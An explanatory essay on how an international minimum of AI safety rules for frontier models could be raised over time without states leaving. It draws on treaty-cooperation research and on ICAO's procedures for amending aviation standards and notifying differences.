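# How international AI safety minimums could tighten over time without losing members

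## Why a common minimum starts low and why raising it can cost members

An international AI safety minimum is a set of protections that every state in an agreement agrees to require of AI developers on its territory. It is also called a floor, because a state may require more than the agreed level but not less. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A floor for them could have four parts. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and outside evaluators would examine it too. Developers would report serious incidents to a public authority, which would share the reports with other countries. They would also protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

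No binding worldwide AI safety minimum exists. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, urged mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), creates no legal duty. Company pledges such as the Paris Call for AI Safety are not legally binding either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the Paris Call by November, and the French group CeSIA criticised it for lacking enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

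States usually create binding rules for one another by treaty, a written agreement under international law. A government first signs the text to show that it approves, but the treaty binds the state only after ratification, the formal consent that in most countries needs a vote in parliament. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) treats ratification as the real decision to take part. An amendment changes an existing treaty, and under many treaties it binds only the states that ratify it. A state can also formally withdraw, usually after a period of notice. A government that dislikes a stricter rule may therefore be able to avoid it by declining to ratify the amendment and remaining under the old text, or by leaving the treaty.

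Civil aviation is the main field in which states have raised a common safety minimum many times while nearly all of them stayed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, writes and regularly revises safety standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic services. Almost every country is a member, and a country that does not follow a standard can stay in by reporting how its own rule differs.

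### The least enthusiastic state

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the classic explanation of low floors in 1980, in a book on managing fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. He called it the law of the least ambitious programme. If all significant parties must agree to a rule, and if they consider it on its own merits, they will adopt only "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace the law to three assumptions. An international decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, each state judges a proposal by the consequences it expects, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

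Suppose nine governments would accept outside evaluation of every frontier model, but a tenth would accept only a duty to report incidents. If all ten must consent, the common minimum is incident reporting. The nine can still do more at home, but they cannot put it into the common rule. Underdal acknowledged that arguments, side-payments and political pressure sometimes move the reluctant government. The prediction of a low minimum therefore assumes that each government judges the rule on its own merits, since a state may accept a rule it dislikes in return for something else.

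In 1998 he narrowed the claim, arguing that only a pivotal party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a veto in practice. Size alone does not make a state pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. For a rule on testing frontier models, a country that hosts several of the leading developers is pivotal on almost any view, while a country with none may not be.

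Many organisations do not formally require unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the decision rules on paper and 79 per cent of those in use. Qualified majority voting, which needs more than half the votes, falls from 22 per cent on paper to 8 per cent in use. Negotiators who could outvote a minority evidently prefer not to. A likely reason is that an outvoted state can ignore the decision or leave.

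Where leaving is difficult, governments have overcome the least willing state's resistance. In the 1980s the members of the European Community negotiated limits on emissions from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule, and the United Kingdom was the most reluctant. The other governments compensated its allies one after another until it stood alone and gave way. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled in the same period because more states were unwilling, but succeeded once majority voting replaced unanimity. The order of votes can also change the result. When two states both prefer either of two new rules to no rule at all, the less keen state can veto the stricter rule if it comes up first, knowing that the other will settle for the milder one. If the milder rule comes up first, the keener state can veto it, and the less keen state then accepts the stricter one.

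Unanimity lets any one state block a new minimum, but it also lets any one state block the repeal of an existing one, provided the rule stays in force until members agree to change it. Voting rules short of unanimity can have a similar effect. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, members need a two-thirds majority to place a species under a complete trade ban or to remove it, so just over one third of the votes can keep a ban in place.

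A ratchet is an arrangement in which states can easily raise a standard but find it hard to lower one. Unanimity provides only half of this, because it makes raising a standard as hard as lowering it. It also protects a standard only while members stay, since a government that lacks the votes to weaken the standard can leave instead. Hovi and Sprinz state this condition themselves, and note that a state may lose less by leaving an environmental treaty than by leaving an organisation as complex as the European Union.

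### Depth against participation

Underdal's law concerns what states will agree to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examined what states do after they agree, and argued against the "managerial" school of international lawyers and political scientists. Members of that school, most prominently Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that breaches come mainly from unclear texts, lack of capacity and changed circumstances, and that advice, assistance and openness are better remedies than sanctions.

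In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states usually comply with treaties, but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They describe a school board member who finds that orchestras in a district with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras elsewhere. She decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music. States can also choose easier commitments, so high compliance may mean that they keep difficult promises without any threat of punishment, or only that they make easy ones. The paper measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An AI minimum that required only what the leading developers already do would have perfect compliance and no depth.

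In a model of two trading countries, each would set a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. Under a treaty both cut their tariffs, but each can gain in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. Cheating is deterred by the threat that the other country will return to high tariffs for a time. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threatened punishment of two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37 per cent. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs, but the pattern is more general. As the cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so each further cut needs a heavier threat.

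Trade policy offered some support. Governments strengthened enforcement when they deepened their commitments in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. Previously, either party to a dispute could block the findings of the panel that heard it. Under the new rules, the findings stand unless all members agree to reject them. By contrast, governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan against sea pollution by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and Downs and colleagues report that pollution then rose.

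If demanding agreements need enforcement and governments are reluctant to enforce them, one option is to admit only states that will seldom be tempted to cheat. That smaller group could set a higher standard and maintain it. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility in 1996, but when they asked whether states must choose between a demanding agreement and a wide one, they answered, "We do not know."

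Two years later the same three authors took up admission itself in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, which deals with entry standards and with the order and speed in which candidates join. They argued that an organisation that begins small and adds members in sequence will tend to end up deeper than one that begins large. The reasoning is easy to follow with eleven states in a line, from the keenest to the least keen, that choose one common policy by majority vote. If all eleven belong, the sixth state has the median position and its preference wins. If only the first five belong, the third state's preference wins, and that is a stricter policy. The founders can then admit the others as those states become willing to live with the rule. (Downs and colleagues used a two-thirds majority, which moves the numbers and leaves the reasoning as it was.)

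*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, points out that a regime founded with no conflict between depth and width may develop one as it grows, since under a consensus practice each new member is one more government whose agreement the others need.

### When members can differ

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the conflict between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy. That is true of some agreements, such as a currency union with one money supply or a customs union with one external tariff. Many others let the level vary, as the Kyoto Protocol did by setting individual emissions limits for the countries it bound. If two countries on a shared sea are ready for deep cuts in pollution and a third is not, the first two gain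 nothing by relaxing their own limits to attract the third, because letting them pollute more does nothing for a country that wants to keep polluting itself. All three do better if the first two accept strict limits and the third accepts a loose one that is still below its present level of pollution.

Gilligan modelled this as a bargaining game in which one state proposes limits for everybody. In a numerical example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five brings the total down to 2.182, with the reluctant fifth state emitting 1.34, the proposing state 0.514 and the other three 0.11 each. If the four more willing states exclude the fifth, it goes back to emitting 2. The agreement becomes shallower as well as narrower, because the four cut less when they no longer receive anything from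 the fifth in exchange. Total pollution is then 3.465 instead of 2.182.

The fifth state, however, would benefit most from staying outside the treaty, where it would gain from the others' cuts without making any. In the model, it joins only because the treaty fails if any invited state refuses, and everyone must then bargain again. Real treaties can usually enter into force without every invited state, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. His result removes one reason for low floors, the belief that a reluctant member must lower the others' commitments to its own level, but states still have an incentive to stay out and let others make the cuts.

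An AI minimum would include some rules that countries need to share and others that could vary. Evaluators need a common test procedure to rely on results from another country, so the assumption of one policy for all is close to the truth for that rule. The share of models that outside evaluators examine, or the date by which developers must meet a security requirement, could differ from country to country.

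### What ratification records show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and how many states had ratified it by 2006. The number of ratifications ranged from 1 to 180. Their regression controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open, since older treaties have had more time to gain members. The table shows the difference in ratifications associated with each feature when the others stay the same.

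| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | −30% | yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | no |
| Enforcement provisions | +6% | no |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | yes |

Treaties with precise targets tend to have fewer members, as pessimists would expect. Treaties with monitoring and enforcement do not, and those that offer money and technical help tend to have many more. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

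Bernauer and colleagues concede that much of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be nominal, in which case governments had no reason to fear it. Downs and colleagues would likewise say that the evidence cannot show how states react to penalties that hurt. The figure for aid to developing countries is very large, probably in part because treaties that offer such aid are often meant to be universal from the start. The count also gives every ratification the same weight, but the absence of the country that hosts the leading laboratories would weaken an AI agreement more than the absence of a small state that hosts none.

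Bernauer and colleagues left amendments out of their data, which is the most serious gap when applying their findings to a minimum that rises. They compared different treaties at a single date and did not follow one treaty before and after its members tightened it. The 30 per cent figure is therefore about how many states join a precise treaty, not how many leave when a vague one becomes precise.

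Other tests give broadly similar results. Spilker and Koubi (2016) examined the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. They found that "hard" treaties deter ratification, and that countries whose constitutions require a parliamentary supermajority ratify less often. Bellelli and colleagues, who surveyed this literature, report a study of 55 agreements that contradicts part of it. In that study, agreements with precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because precision made the promises credible. Bellelli and colleagues also cite a study of only two climate treaties, which found that flexibility provisions soften the deterrent effect of tight obligations. They accept that, on balance, strictness reduces membership, but call the existing results patchy.

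### Ten states and one floor

Suppose ten states differ in the strictest rule they will accept. The first accepts a strictness of at most 1, the second at most 2, and so on up to the tenth, which accepts at most 10. A state leaves any agreement that exceeds its limit. Each member provides exactly as much protection as the rule requires, and states outside the agreement provide none. Total protection is the sum across all ten states.

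If all ten must consent, Underdal's law applies, so the floor is 1 and the total is 10. If the keener states insist on a uniform floor of 5, states 1 to 4 leave and the other six supply 5 each, for a total of 30. If the floor is 5 but a state can remain a member while openly reporting that it does less, states 1 to 4 stay and supply what they can tolerate, while the other six meet the floor. The total is then 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + (6 × 5) = 40.

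| Floor | Members under a uniform rule | Total protection, uniform rule | Total protection, all ten stay and report departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 27 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 49 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 55 |

Under the uniform rule, each increase in the floor loses one member. Raising it from level *f* to the next level gains one unit from each of the 10 − *f* states that stay and loses the *f* units that the departing state supplied, a net change of 10 − 2*f*. The first increases therefore raise the total even though a member leaves each time. Moving from level 5 to 6 leaves the total unchanged, and every increase beyond 6 reduces it.

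These numbers depend on assumptions about exit. States that leave may keep some of the rules they had. If the four that leave at a floor of 5 each go on supplying 1 unit, the uniform rule yields 34 instead of 30. Exit may also spread. If state 5 accepts strictness 5 only as long as its competitor, state 4, carries a similar burden, it will follow state 4 out, and the five remaining members will supply 25. The second case seems more worrying for AI, because governments fear that a safety rule will give an advantage to rivals who do not follow it.

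The right-hand column looks too good, since it implies that members could set the floor at 10 and lose nothing. It assumes that every state does as much as it can tolerate, even with permission to do less. State 9 can easily meet a floor of 5, but if reporting a departure has no consequences, it might report one and supply 2. The four least willing states supply 10 units between them, so the six able states must average more than 3⅓ each for the flexible rule to beat the uniform rule's 30 units. If all six drop to 2, the total is 22. If every state drops to 1, the flexible floor of 5 has the same effect as the consensus floor of 1. A right to depart therefore needs a way to distinguish states that cannot comply from those that would rather not, and to deter the latter from departing. As Downs and colleagues argued about depth, the further a rule goes beyond what a state would choose, the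 more the state gains by evading it.

Adding up the protection of ten states also assumes that each state's effort does some good regardless of what the others do. The same is true in Gilligan's model, where a cut in any country's pollution helps everyone. This assumption fits some AI risks. When one country makes its developers test chatbots for harmful medical advice, patients who use those chatbots are safer whatever other countries do.

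Other risks depend on the weakest link. If someone steals the weights of a dangerous model from the least secure laboratory in the world, they can use them anywhere, so strict security in nine states does not make up for lax security in the tenth. For these risks, the lowest level among the ten states is what counts, and the ranking of the three arrangements changes. The consensus floor of 1 gives a lowest level of 1. The floor of 5 with reported departures gives the same result, because state 1 still supplies only 1, and the additional 30 units from the other states do not reduce the risk. The uniform floor of 5 is the worst of the three, with a lowest level of 0, because it leaves four states outside with no protection at all. For this type of risk, helping or pressuring state 1 would do more good than raising the floor for willing members.

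However, not every state has to count as a link. Gilligan's model includes only the states that matter for the problem, just as an agreement on the Black Sea concerns the countries on its shores. If only states 8, 9 and 10 host developers able to train a dangerous model, a uniform floor of 8 keeps all three as members, and the lowest relevant level is 8 even though the other seven states have not joined. Once a developer in state 2 catches up, the lowest relevant level falls to 0 because state 2 is outside the agreement, and the other three cannot raise it by doing more.

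## How ICAO raises an aviation standard

When ICAO tightens a safety rule, the new rule applies even to a member that does nothing, so the 193 members do not have to ratify each change. Governments made this possible in 1944 by dividing their rules between two sets of texts. The Chicago Convention contains the general principles, such as each state's sovereignty over its airspace, and it rarely changes. Its 19 Annexes contain the technical rules, and ICAO changes several of them every year. ICAO counts more than 12,000 provisions in the Annexes and six companion volumes of procedures. A provision is a Standard if ICAO considers uniform application necessary, and a Recommended Practice if ICAO considers it only desirable.

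Under Article 37 of the Convention, members agree to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, and ICAO must adopt and amend standards "from time to time, as may be necessary". Article 54(l) gives this work to the ICAO Council, a governing body of member states that all members elect every three years. The Council designates the standards as Annexes "for convenience", so they are legally separate from the treaty text and the Council can change them without amending the treaty.

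Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt a standard. The standard then takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council chooses, "unless in the meantime a majority of the contracting States register their disapproval". A state thus gives its formal consent once, when it joins the Convention, and that consent covers standards written later.

### One amendment from proposal to application

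In March 2026 the Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. Normally the country where an aircraft crashes investigates through an independent authority, solely to prevent further accidents. The possibility that some recent accidents resulted from "unlawful interference", such as sabotage or hijacking, raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently. ICAO reported that authorities had sometimes ended an investigation or handed it over entirely to another organisation, so the final safety report came late or not at all.

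Two of ICAO's standing panels of specialists, one on accident investigation and one on safety management, worked on Amendment 20 for several years. A panel's proposal goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. According to Poland's aviation regulator, ULC, the Commission checks the technical content and reviews the text, and states and international organisations then comment on it. After a final review, the Commission recommends the text to the Council. ICAO consulted its members by letter on drafts of Amendment 20 in 2023 and 2025.

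The Council adopted the amendment on 27 March 2026, when it had 36 members and adoption needed 24 votes. It now has 40 members, so adoption needs 27.

After ICAO adopts an amendment, states have until the effective date to disapprove it. On that date, the new text becomes part of the Annex. By the applicability date, states should have put the rule into their own law and practice or told ICAO how their own rule differs. The table compares Amendment 20 with two amendments from the previous two years.

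| Amendment | Subject | Adopted | Effective | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 12, no. 19 | Search and rescue | 18 March 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Annex 15, no. 44 | Aeronautical information | 2 April 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 27 November 2025 |
| Annex 13, no. 20 | Accident investigation | 27 March 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 23 November 2028 |

The first two amendments follow the usual schedule, with about four months to the effective date and about four more to the applicability date. ICAO announced the 2024 dates in a letter to its members and sent a similar letter a year later (ICAO, 2025). In both letters the Council excluded "any part" of the amendment that a majority had disapproved, so states can reject one provision without blocking the others. The effective date of Amendment 20 comes from ICAO's *Annex 13* (2026).

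The Council allows four months because the Convention's three-month period would otherwise shrink while letters are in transit. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the effective date falls four months after the last day of the Council session. *Adoption of Amendment 94 to Annex 10, Vol III* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF, gives another amendment from the same season an adoption date of 14 April and an effective date of 3 August, which left governments more than three and a half months to object.

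Applicability dates vary much more. States have over two years to bring their laws and procedures into line with Amendment 20. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) includes rules on obstacle-free airspace around runways, which will not apply until 21 November 2030.

ICAO puts the time from a first proposal to adoption at about two years. The Annex 15 amendment took longer, although it only carried through a new definition of "meteorological authority". The Air Navigation Commission first reviewed the proposal on 24 November 2022, according to ICAO's record of a companion change. The consultation letter went out on 26 January 2023, and the Commission's final review was on 13 June 2024. The amendment was adopted 28 months after the first review and became applicable three years after it.

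Amendment 20 also shows how modest a raise can be. ICAO describes new guidance as central to the amendment, but this guidance only lists measures that states "may" take when a conflict of interest threatens an investigation, such as delegating it to another state or inviting observers. The amendment's firmest part is that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay, and ICAO presents even this as a clarification. A government that already investigates accidents properly would have to change little, so for that government the amendment has little of what Downs and colleagues call depth.

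### What it takes to stop an amendment

Under Article 90, an amendment takes effect unless a majority of the 193 members, or 97 governments, object in time. A government that does nothing therefore counts in favour of a new rule, whereas under ratification it counts against it. Suppose 60 governments actively support a rule, 10 oppose it and 123 do nothing. The rule would take effect under Article 90, but it would fail if it needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, or 129 governments.

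Some governments decide before the ICAO Council votes on an amendment that they will not object to it. Ten days before the vote on Amendment 20, ministers of the EU states agreed a common position in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (Council of the European Union, 2026). EU states with seats on the ICAO Council were to support the amendment, and every EU state was then to "not register any disapproval". If EU law still differed from the new Standards when they became applicable, the EU states would notify ICAO of the difference.

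According to the SKYbrary article, a majority of states has never disapproved an amendment. This may be partly because years of panel work and consultation remove whatever many states would reject. A government that dislikes a Standard also seldom needs 96 other states to join it in disapproving, since Article 38 allows it to notify a difference and stay in ICAO. If governments mostly rely on that right, the lack of majority disapprovals is weak evidence that they accept the rules.

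The two-thirds vote in the Council weakens the law of the least ambitious programme. Suppose the strictest levels that ten states would accept range from 1 to 10. If all ten had to agree, the rule could be no stricter than level 1. If only seven must agree, it can rise to level 4, because states 4 to 10 all accept that level. States 1 to 3 must then leave, comply against their wishes or report that they depart from the rule. The effect can be smaller than the formal threshold suggests, because international bodies often seek consensus where they could vote, according to Hovi and Sprinz's figures.

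Article 90 makes a Standard easier to raise but no harder to lower. The ICAO Council can delete a rule by the same vote and the same tacit acceptance by member states, and the amendment that Fiji's authority summarised deletes an obsolete chapter on radar data links this way. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) describes an item on the March 2026 agenda as "re-introducing" a requirement for two independent means of locating an aircraft after a crash, which implies that ICAO had dropped it at some point. With 40 members on the ICAO Council, 14 votes can block a proposal to strengthen or weaken a rule. As under CITES, the existing rule then stays in force, which gives Standards most of their formal protection.

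### Changing the Convention itself

Article 94 governs amendments to the Convention. Two-thirds of the Assembly, the meeting of all members, must approve the text. The Assembly then sets the number of ratifications needed for the amendment to take effect, which must be at least two-thirds of the members. As is usual for treaties, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

| Change to the Convention | Signed | In force | Time taken |
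|---|---|---|---|
| Article 83 *bis*: a state can transfer safety duties for leased aircraft to the airline's home state | 6 October 1980 | 20 June 1997 | 16 years 8 months |
| Article 3 *bis*: states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight | 10 May 1984 | 1 October 1998 | 14 years 4 months |
| Article 50(a): the Council grows from 36 to 40 members | 6 October 2016 | 12 June 2026 | 9 years 8 months |

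Article 83 *bis* now has 181 parties, according to ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. The United States ratified it in 1982, Japan in 1998 and Somalia in 2023. ICAO's members approved Article 3 *bis* after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, yet ICAO lists only 164 parties to it. According to a footnote in ICAO's edition of the Convention, the article is in force only for states that have ratified it. Zambia did so in May 2026, 42 years after the signing. States that join ICAO later don't have this choice. Tuvalu in 2017 and Dominica in 2019 became parties to every amendment then in force when they joined the Convention, so only older members remain under the old text.

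Enlarging the Council from 36 to 40 seats needed 128 ratifications, two-thirds of the 191 members that ICAO had in 2016. By August 2024, nearly eight years after the signing, 100 states had ratified (ICAO, 2024). ICAO announced the 128th ratification, from Ecuador, in June 2026. Slow ratification does not necessarily mean opposition. According to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026), Iran, Antigua and Barbuda, and Japan ratified within a month after the change took effect, when their ratifications could no longer affect the outcome. In practice, the change also applied to states that had not ratified it, because the Council could not have a different number of seats for different members.

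Article 94(b) provides a harsher remedy. If the Assembly considers an amendment important enough, it can decide in advance that a state which has not ratified by a set deadline "shall thereupon cease to be a member of the Organization". This would keep the rule uniform by removing states that do not ratify, whereas the Annex procedure avoids losing members. The Assembly evidently did not attach this condition to Article 3 *bis*, since nearly 30 states have not ratified it and remain members.

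### Complaints about the procedure

Because the procedure is easy, ICAO changes its standards often. In a 2016 resolution, its Assembly acknowledged that many members struggle to keep up with frequent amendments. The EU's coordination note lists 13 amendments for adoption at the March 2026 session, in addition to Amendment 20. Five of the 13 mainly put the same revised definition of area navigation (flying a chosen path without following ground beacons) into five separate texts. A small aviation authority has to check each of these texts against national law.

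In the same resolution, the Assembly set out a policy of keeping the Annexes stable. The Council should amend each Annex at most once per calendar year, and only on matters significant for safety, regularity and efficiency. One amendment can cover several unrelated subjects, so the yearly limit restricts the number of amendments more than the number of changes. The Assembly also wants the Annexes to contain broad, mature requirements, with detailed specifications in separate documents. The Council may act on those specifications without consulting states, though members should receive at least 30 days' notice. The Council can also skip consultation on an Annex when it considers action urgent. This exception would matter more for AI because the technology changes so fast.

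The United States raised a different problem in a 2022 working paper for ICAO's Assembly, a version of which Thailand co-sponsored. Once ICAO has published an applicability date, it can change that date only through another amendment. The United States argued that some dates "were not achievable from the outset" and that the pandemic had made them harder to meet by disrupting supply chains. Its examples included the dates for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and for equipment that automatically tracks an aircraft in distress. Before airlines can comply with such a rule, manufacturers have to develop the equipment and regulators have to write the requirements. The United States proposed estimating the work involved more accurately, staggering dates, and issuing an immature rule first as a Recommended Practice.

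ICAO's March 2026 agenda included a preliminary report on possible remedies and an amendment to postpone the date for rules on remotely piloted aircraft. The EU states favoured spotting difficulties earlier but wanted to keep the existing framework, arguing that dates must be predictable. Their caution is reasonable, because if the Council could postpone a date without a formal vote, governments and airlines that had not prepared would have more reason to wait.

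The remaining complaint is that 27 votes on the 40-member Council are enough to adopt a Standard for 193 states. The Convention requires the Assembly to give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport, to those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and to the main regions of the world. Most of the large aviation states therefore have seats, but the membership list in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) does not include Russia, to which new Standards still apply.

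ICAO defends the process on the grounds that all members can comment on drafts, that the Council may refer a matter to the full Assembly, and that a majority of members can disapprove the result. It also points to the Council's enlargement. The Council's president, Toshiyuki Onuma, welcomed the "broader representation of States and their priorities", and the Assembly filled the new seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The enlargement only slightly raises the number of votes needed to adopt a Standard, from 24 to 27, or from about 12 to 14 per cent of ICAO's membership.

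## How a state can stay in ICAO without meeting a standard

A state that cannot or does not want to meet a new Standard can stay in ICAO by notifying the organization of a difference between the Standard and the state's own rule or practice. No other state has to agree, and the Convention gives ICAO no power to refuse the notice. Once the state has filed it, the Standard no longer binds the state on that point.

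### Filing a difference

Under Article 38 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention), a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a Standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. A government that could comply but prefers its own rule can therefore use this provision too. If ICAO amends a Standard and a state does not change its rules to match, the state has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do. The ICAO Council must then tell all other members at once.

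In practice ICAO asks for notices well after the sixty-day deadline. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 53 to Annex 11* (2024), a letter to all members, concerned a change that helps air traffic controllers, airlines and rescue centres reach one another when an aircraft is in distress. The Council had adopted the change on 18 March, so the sixty days ended on 17 May, 18 days after the letter was dated. ICAO asked members to report differences before 28 October, one month before the rule became applicable. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025) also set the deadline one month before the change became applicable.

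The later date is sensible, because in May a government can only guess what its rules will be in November. Even so, many governments will not have finished by then. The 2024 letter included an estimate that states would need one to two years to put the distress rule into national law and practice, but the rule became applicable only seven months after the letter. A state that worked at the pace ICAO expected would have had to file a difference until it caught up, so some differences are little more than transition periods.

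On the form, the state identifies the paragraph, describes and explains the difference, and gives the date by which it plans to comply. The notice must cover the whole Annex, not only the new text. ICAO asks for regular updates until a difference ends, although a state can carry an old difference forward by confirming that it still applies. A country that neither designs nor builds aircraft need not report that it has no aircraft design rules. Article 38 does not cover Recommended Practices, but the Assembly urges states to report differences from those too.

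Disapproving a standard under Article 90 has no effect unless a majority of members disapprove, and it does not count as notifying a difference. ICAO reminds governments that if their disapproval fails and they still do not intend to follow the standard, they need to send a second notice, of a difference. It also describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", because they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A state that does not comply is therefore in breach only if it has not given notice.

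States can file differences on paper or through the Electronic Filing of Differences system (EFOD), which ICAO runs on the restricted website of its safety audit programme. According to Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013), the ICAO Council invited states in March 2011 to use EFOD as an alternative to paper for most Annexes. ICAO wanted governments to report compliance once, for both the Convention and the audits.

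Reporting differences from ICAO standards takes considerable work. A state goes through each Annex line by line, cites its own law and states its level of compliance. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Compliance Checklist (CC) / Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD)* for the first volume of the airport Annex runs to 399 pages and covers even definitions, such as that of "Gregorian calendar".

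Annex 15 requires each state to publish its significant differences from ICAO standards in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the national manual for pilots and airlines. ICAO holds aircraft operators responsible for knowing where national procedures differ from its own. According to Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures*, Australia publishes its list only online, partly because few people use it, and takes the information from ICAO's audit database. Australia does not publish its differences from the security Annex, presumably because a published gap could help an attacker.

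EU states take a joint position on differences because much of their aviation law is EU law. For the 2026 amendment on accident investigation, the Commission must bring any difference to ministers at least two months before ICAO's deadline (European Union, 2026). As a result, many European states tend to list the same differences.

### Stricter, different or weaker rules

ICAO sorts differences into three categories. Category A is for a state whose rule is more demanding than the Standard or covers something the Standard leaves out. For example, ICAO requires 150 hours of flight time for one type of commercial pilot licence, while the European rules that Hungary applies require 185 (HungaroControl, 2023).

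Category B covers rules that differ in character or achieve the same aim by other means. According to Airservices Australia (2023), for example, Australian law defines "contaminated" but not "contaminated runway". This still gives pilots a usable rule, under which a runway is contaminated if more than a quarter of it is covered by more than 3 millimetres of water or slush, more than 20 millimetres of loose snow, or any compacted snow or ice.

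Category C is for rules that are less protective than the Standard, only partly in force, or missing. NAV Portugal's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices And Procedures* contains a serious example. ICAO requires designers of large aeroplanes to provide protection against explosive and incendiary devices, but Portugal reports that the European certification rules did not require all of it.

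The categories show the direction of a difference but not its importance. Portugal reports a stricter rule for the candela, the unit of light intensity, because its law defines the unit in more detail. New Zealand places "balked landing", a landing that the pilot breaks off, in Category C, the weakest category, because its rules do not define the term, although pilots there commonly use it. In its list for the weather Annex, Airservices Australia (2025) uses Category C both where Australia has no national rule but follows the Standard in practice and where it has no rule and does not follow the Standard. Counting a state's Category C differences would therefore be a poor way to measure how unsafe its aviation is.

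Rich states with strong aviation authorities also use the weakest category, as the Australian entries show. The United States reports in the FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* that its regulations do not currently contain ICAO's operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. This may be because rules for a new technology take longer to write than ICAO's timetable allows. A lack of expertise is probably not the cause.

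### What a difference costs

ICAO does not fine a state or suspend its membership for filing a difference, but other states may refuse to accept its certificates.

Under Article 33, members must recognise the airworthiness certificates and pilot licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered, provided that the requirements for issuing them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. So an airline from a state that meets the minimum can use the same aircraft and crews abroad without other countries certifying them again. A state below the minimum has no right to that recognition, although other states may still grant it.

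Suppose a state grants commercial licences to pilots with 120 hours of flight time where the Standard requires 150. It notifies ICAO of the difference, and its pilots can keep flying at home. But under Article 39, it must record on the licence of each pilot who falls short what is missing, such as 30 hours of flight time. Under Article 40, a pilot with such a licence can fly internationally only with the permission of every state whose territory the flight enters. A pilot from the same state with 200 hours would need no such note, but other states could still decline to recognise the licence, because Article 33 bases recognition on the state's requirements, not the pilot's experience.

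Articles 39 and 40 also apply to an aircraft that failed to meet an airworthiness Standard when its home state certified it. The aircraft's certificate must list the failures, the aircraft needs permission to enter other countries, and another state may refuse to register it. These rules can be expensive for an airline with many foreign routes but cost nothing for one that flies only domestically.

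A state whose licensing rule falls below the minimum loses its claim to recognition under Article 33, whether or not it reports the shortfall. But other governments can refuse recognition only if they know about the weakness, so reporting it may leave a state worse off than staying silent. ICAO's audits reduce the advantage of silence, since an auditor may find what the state left out.

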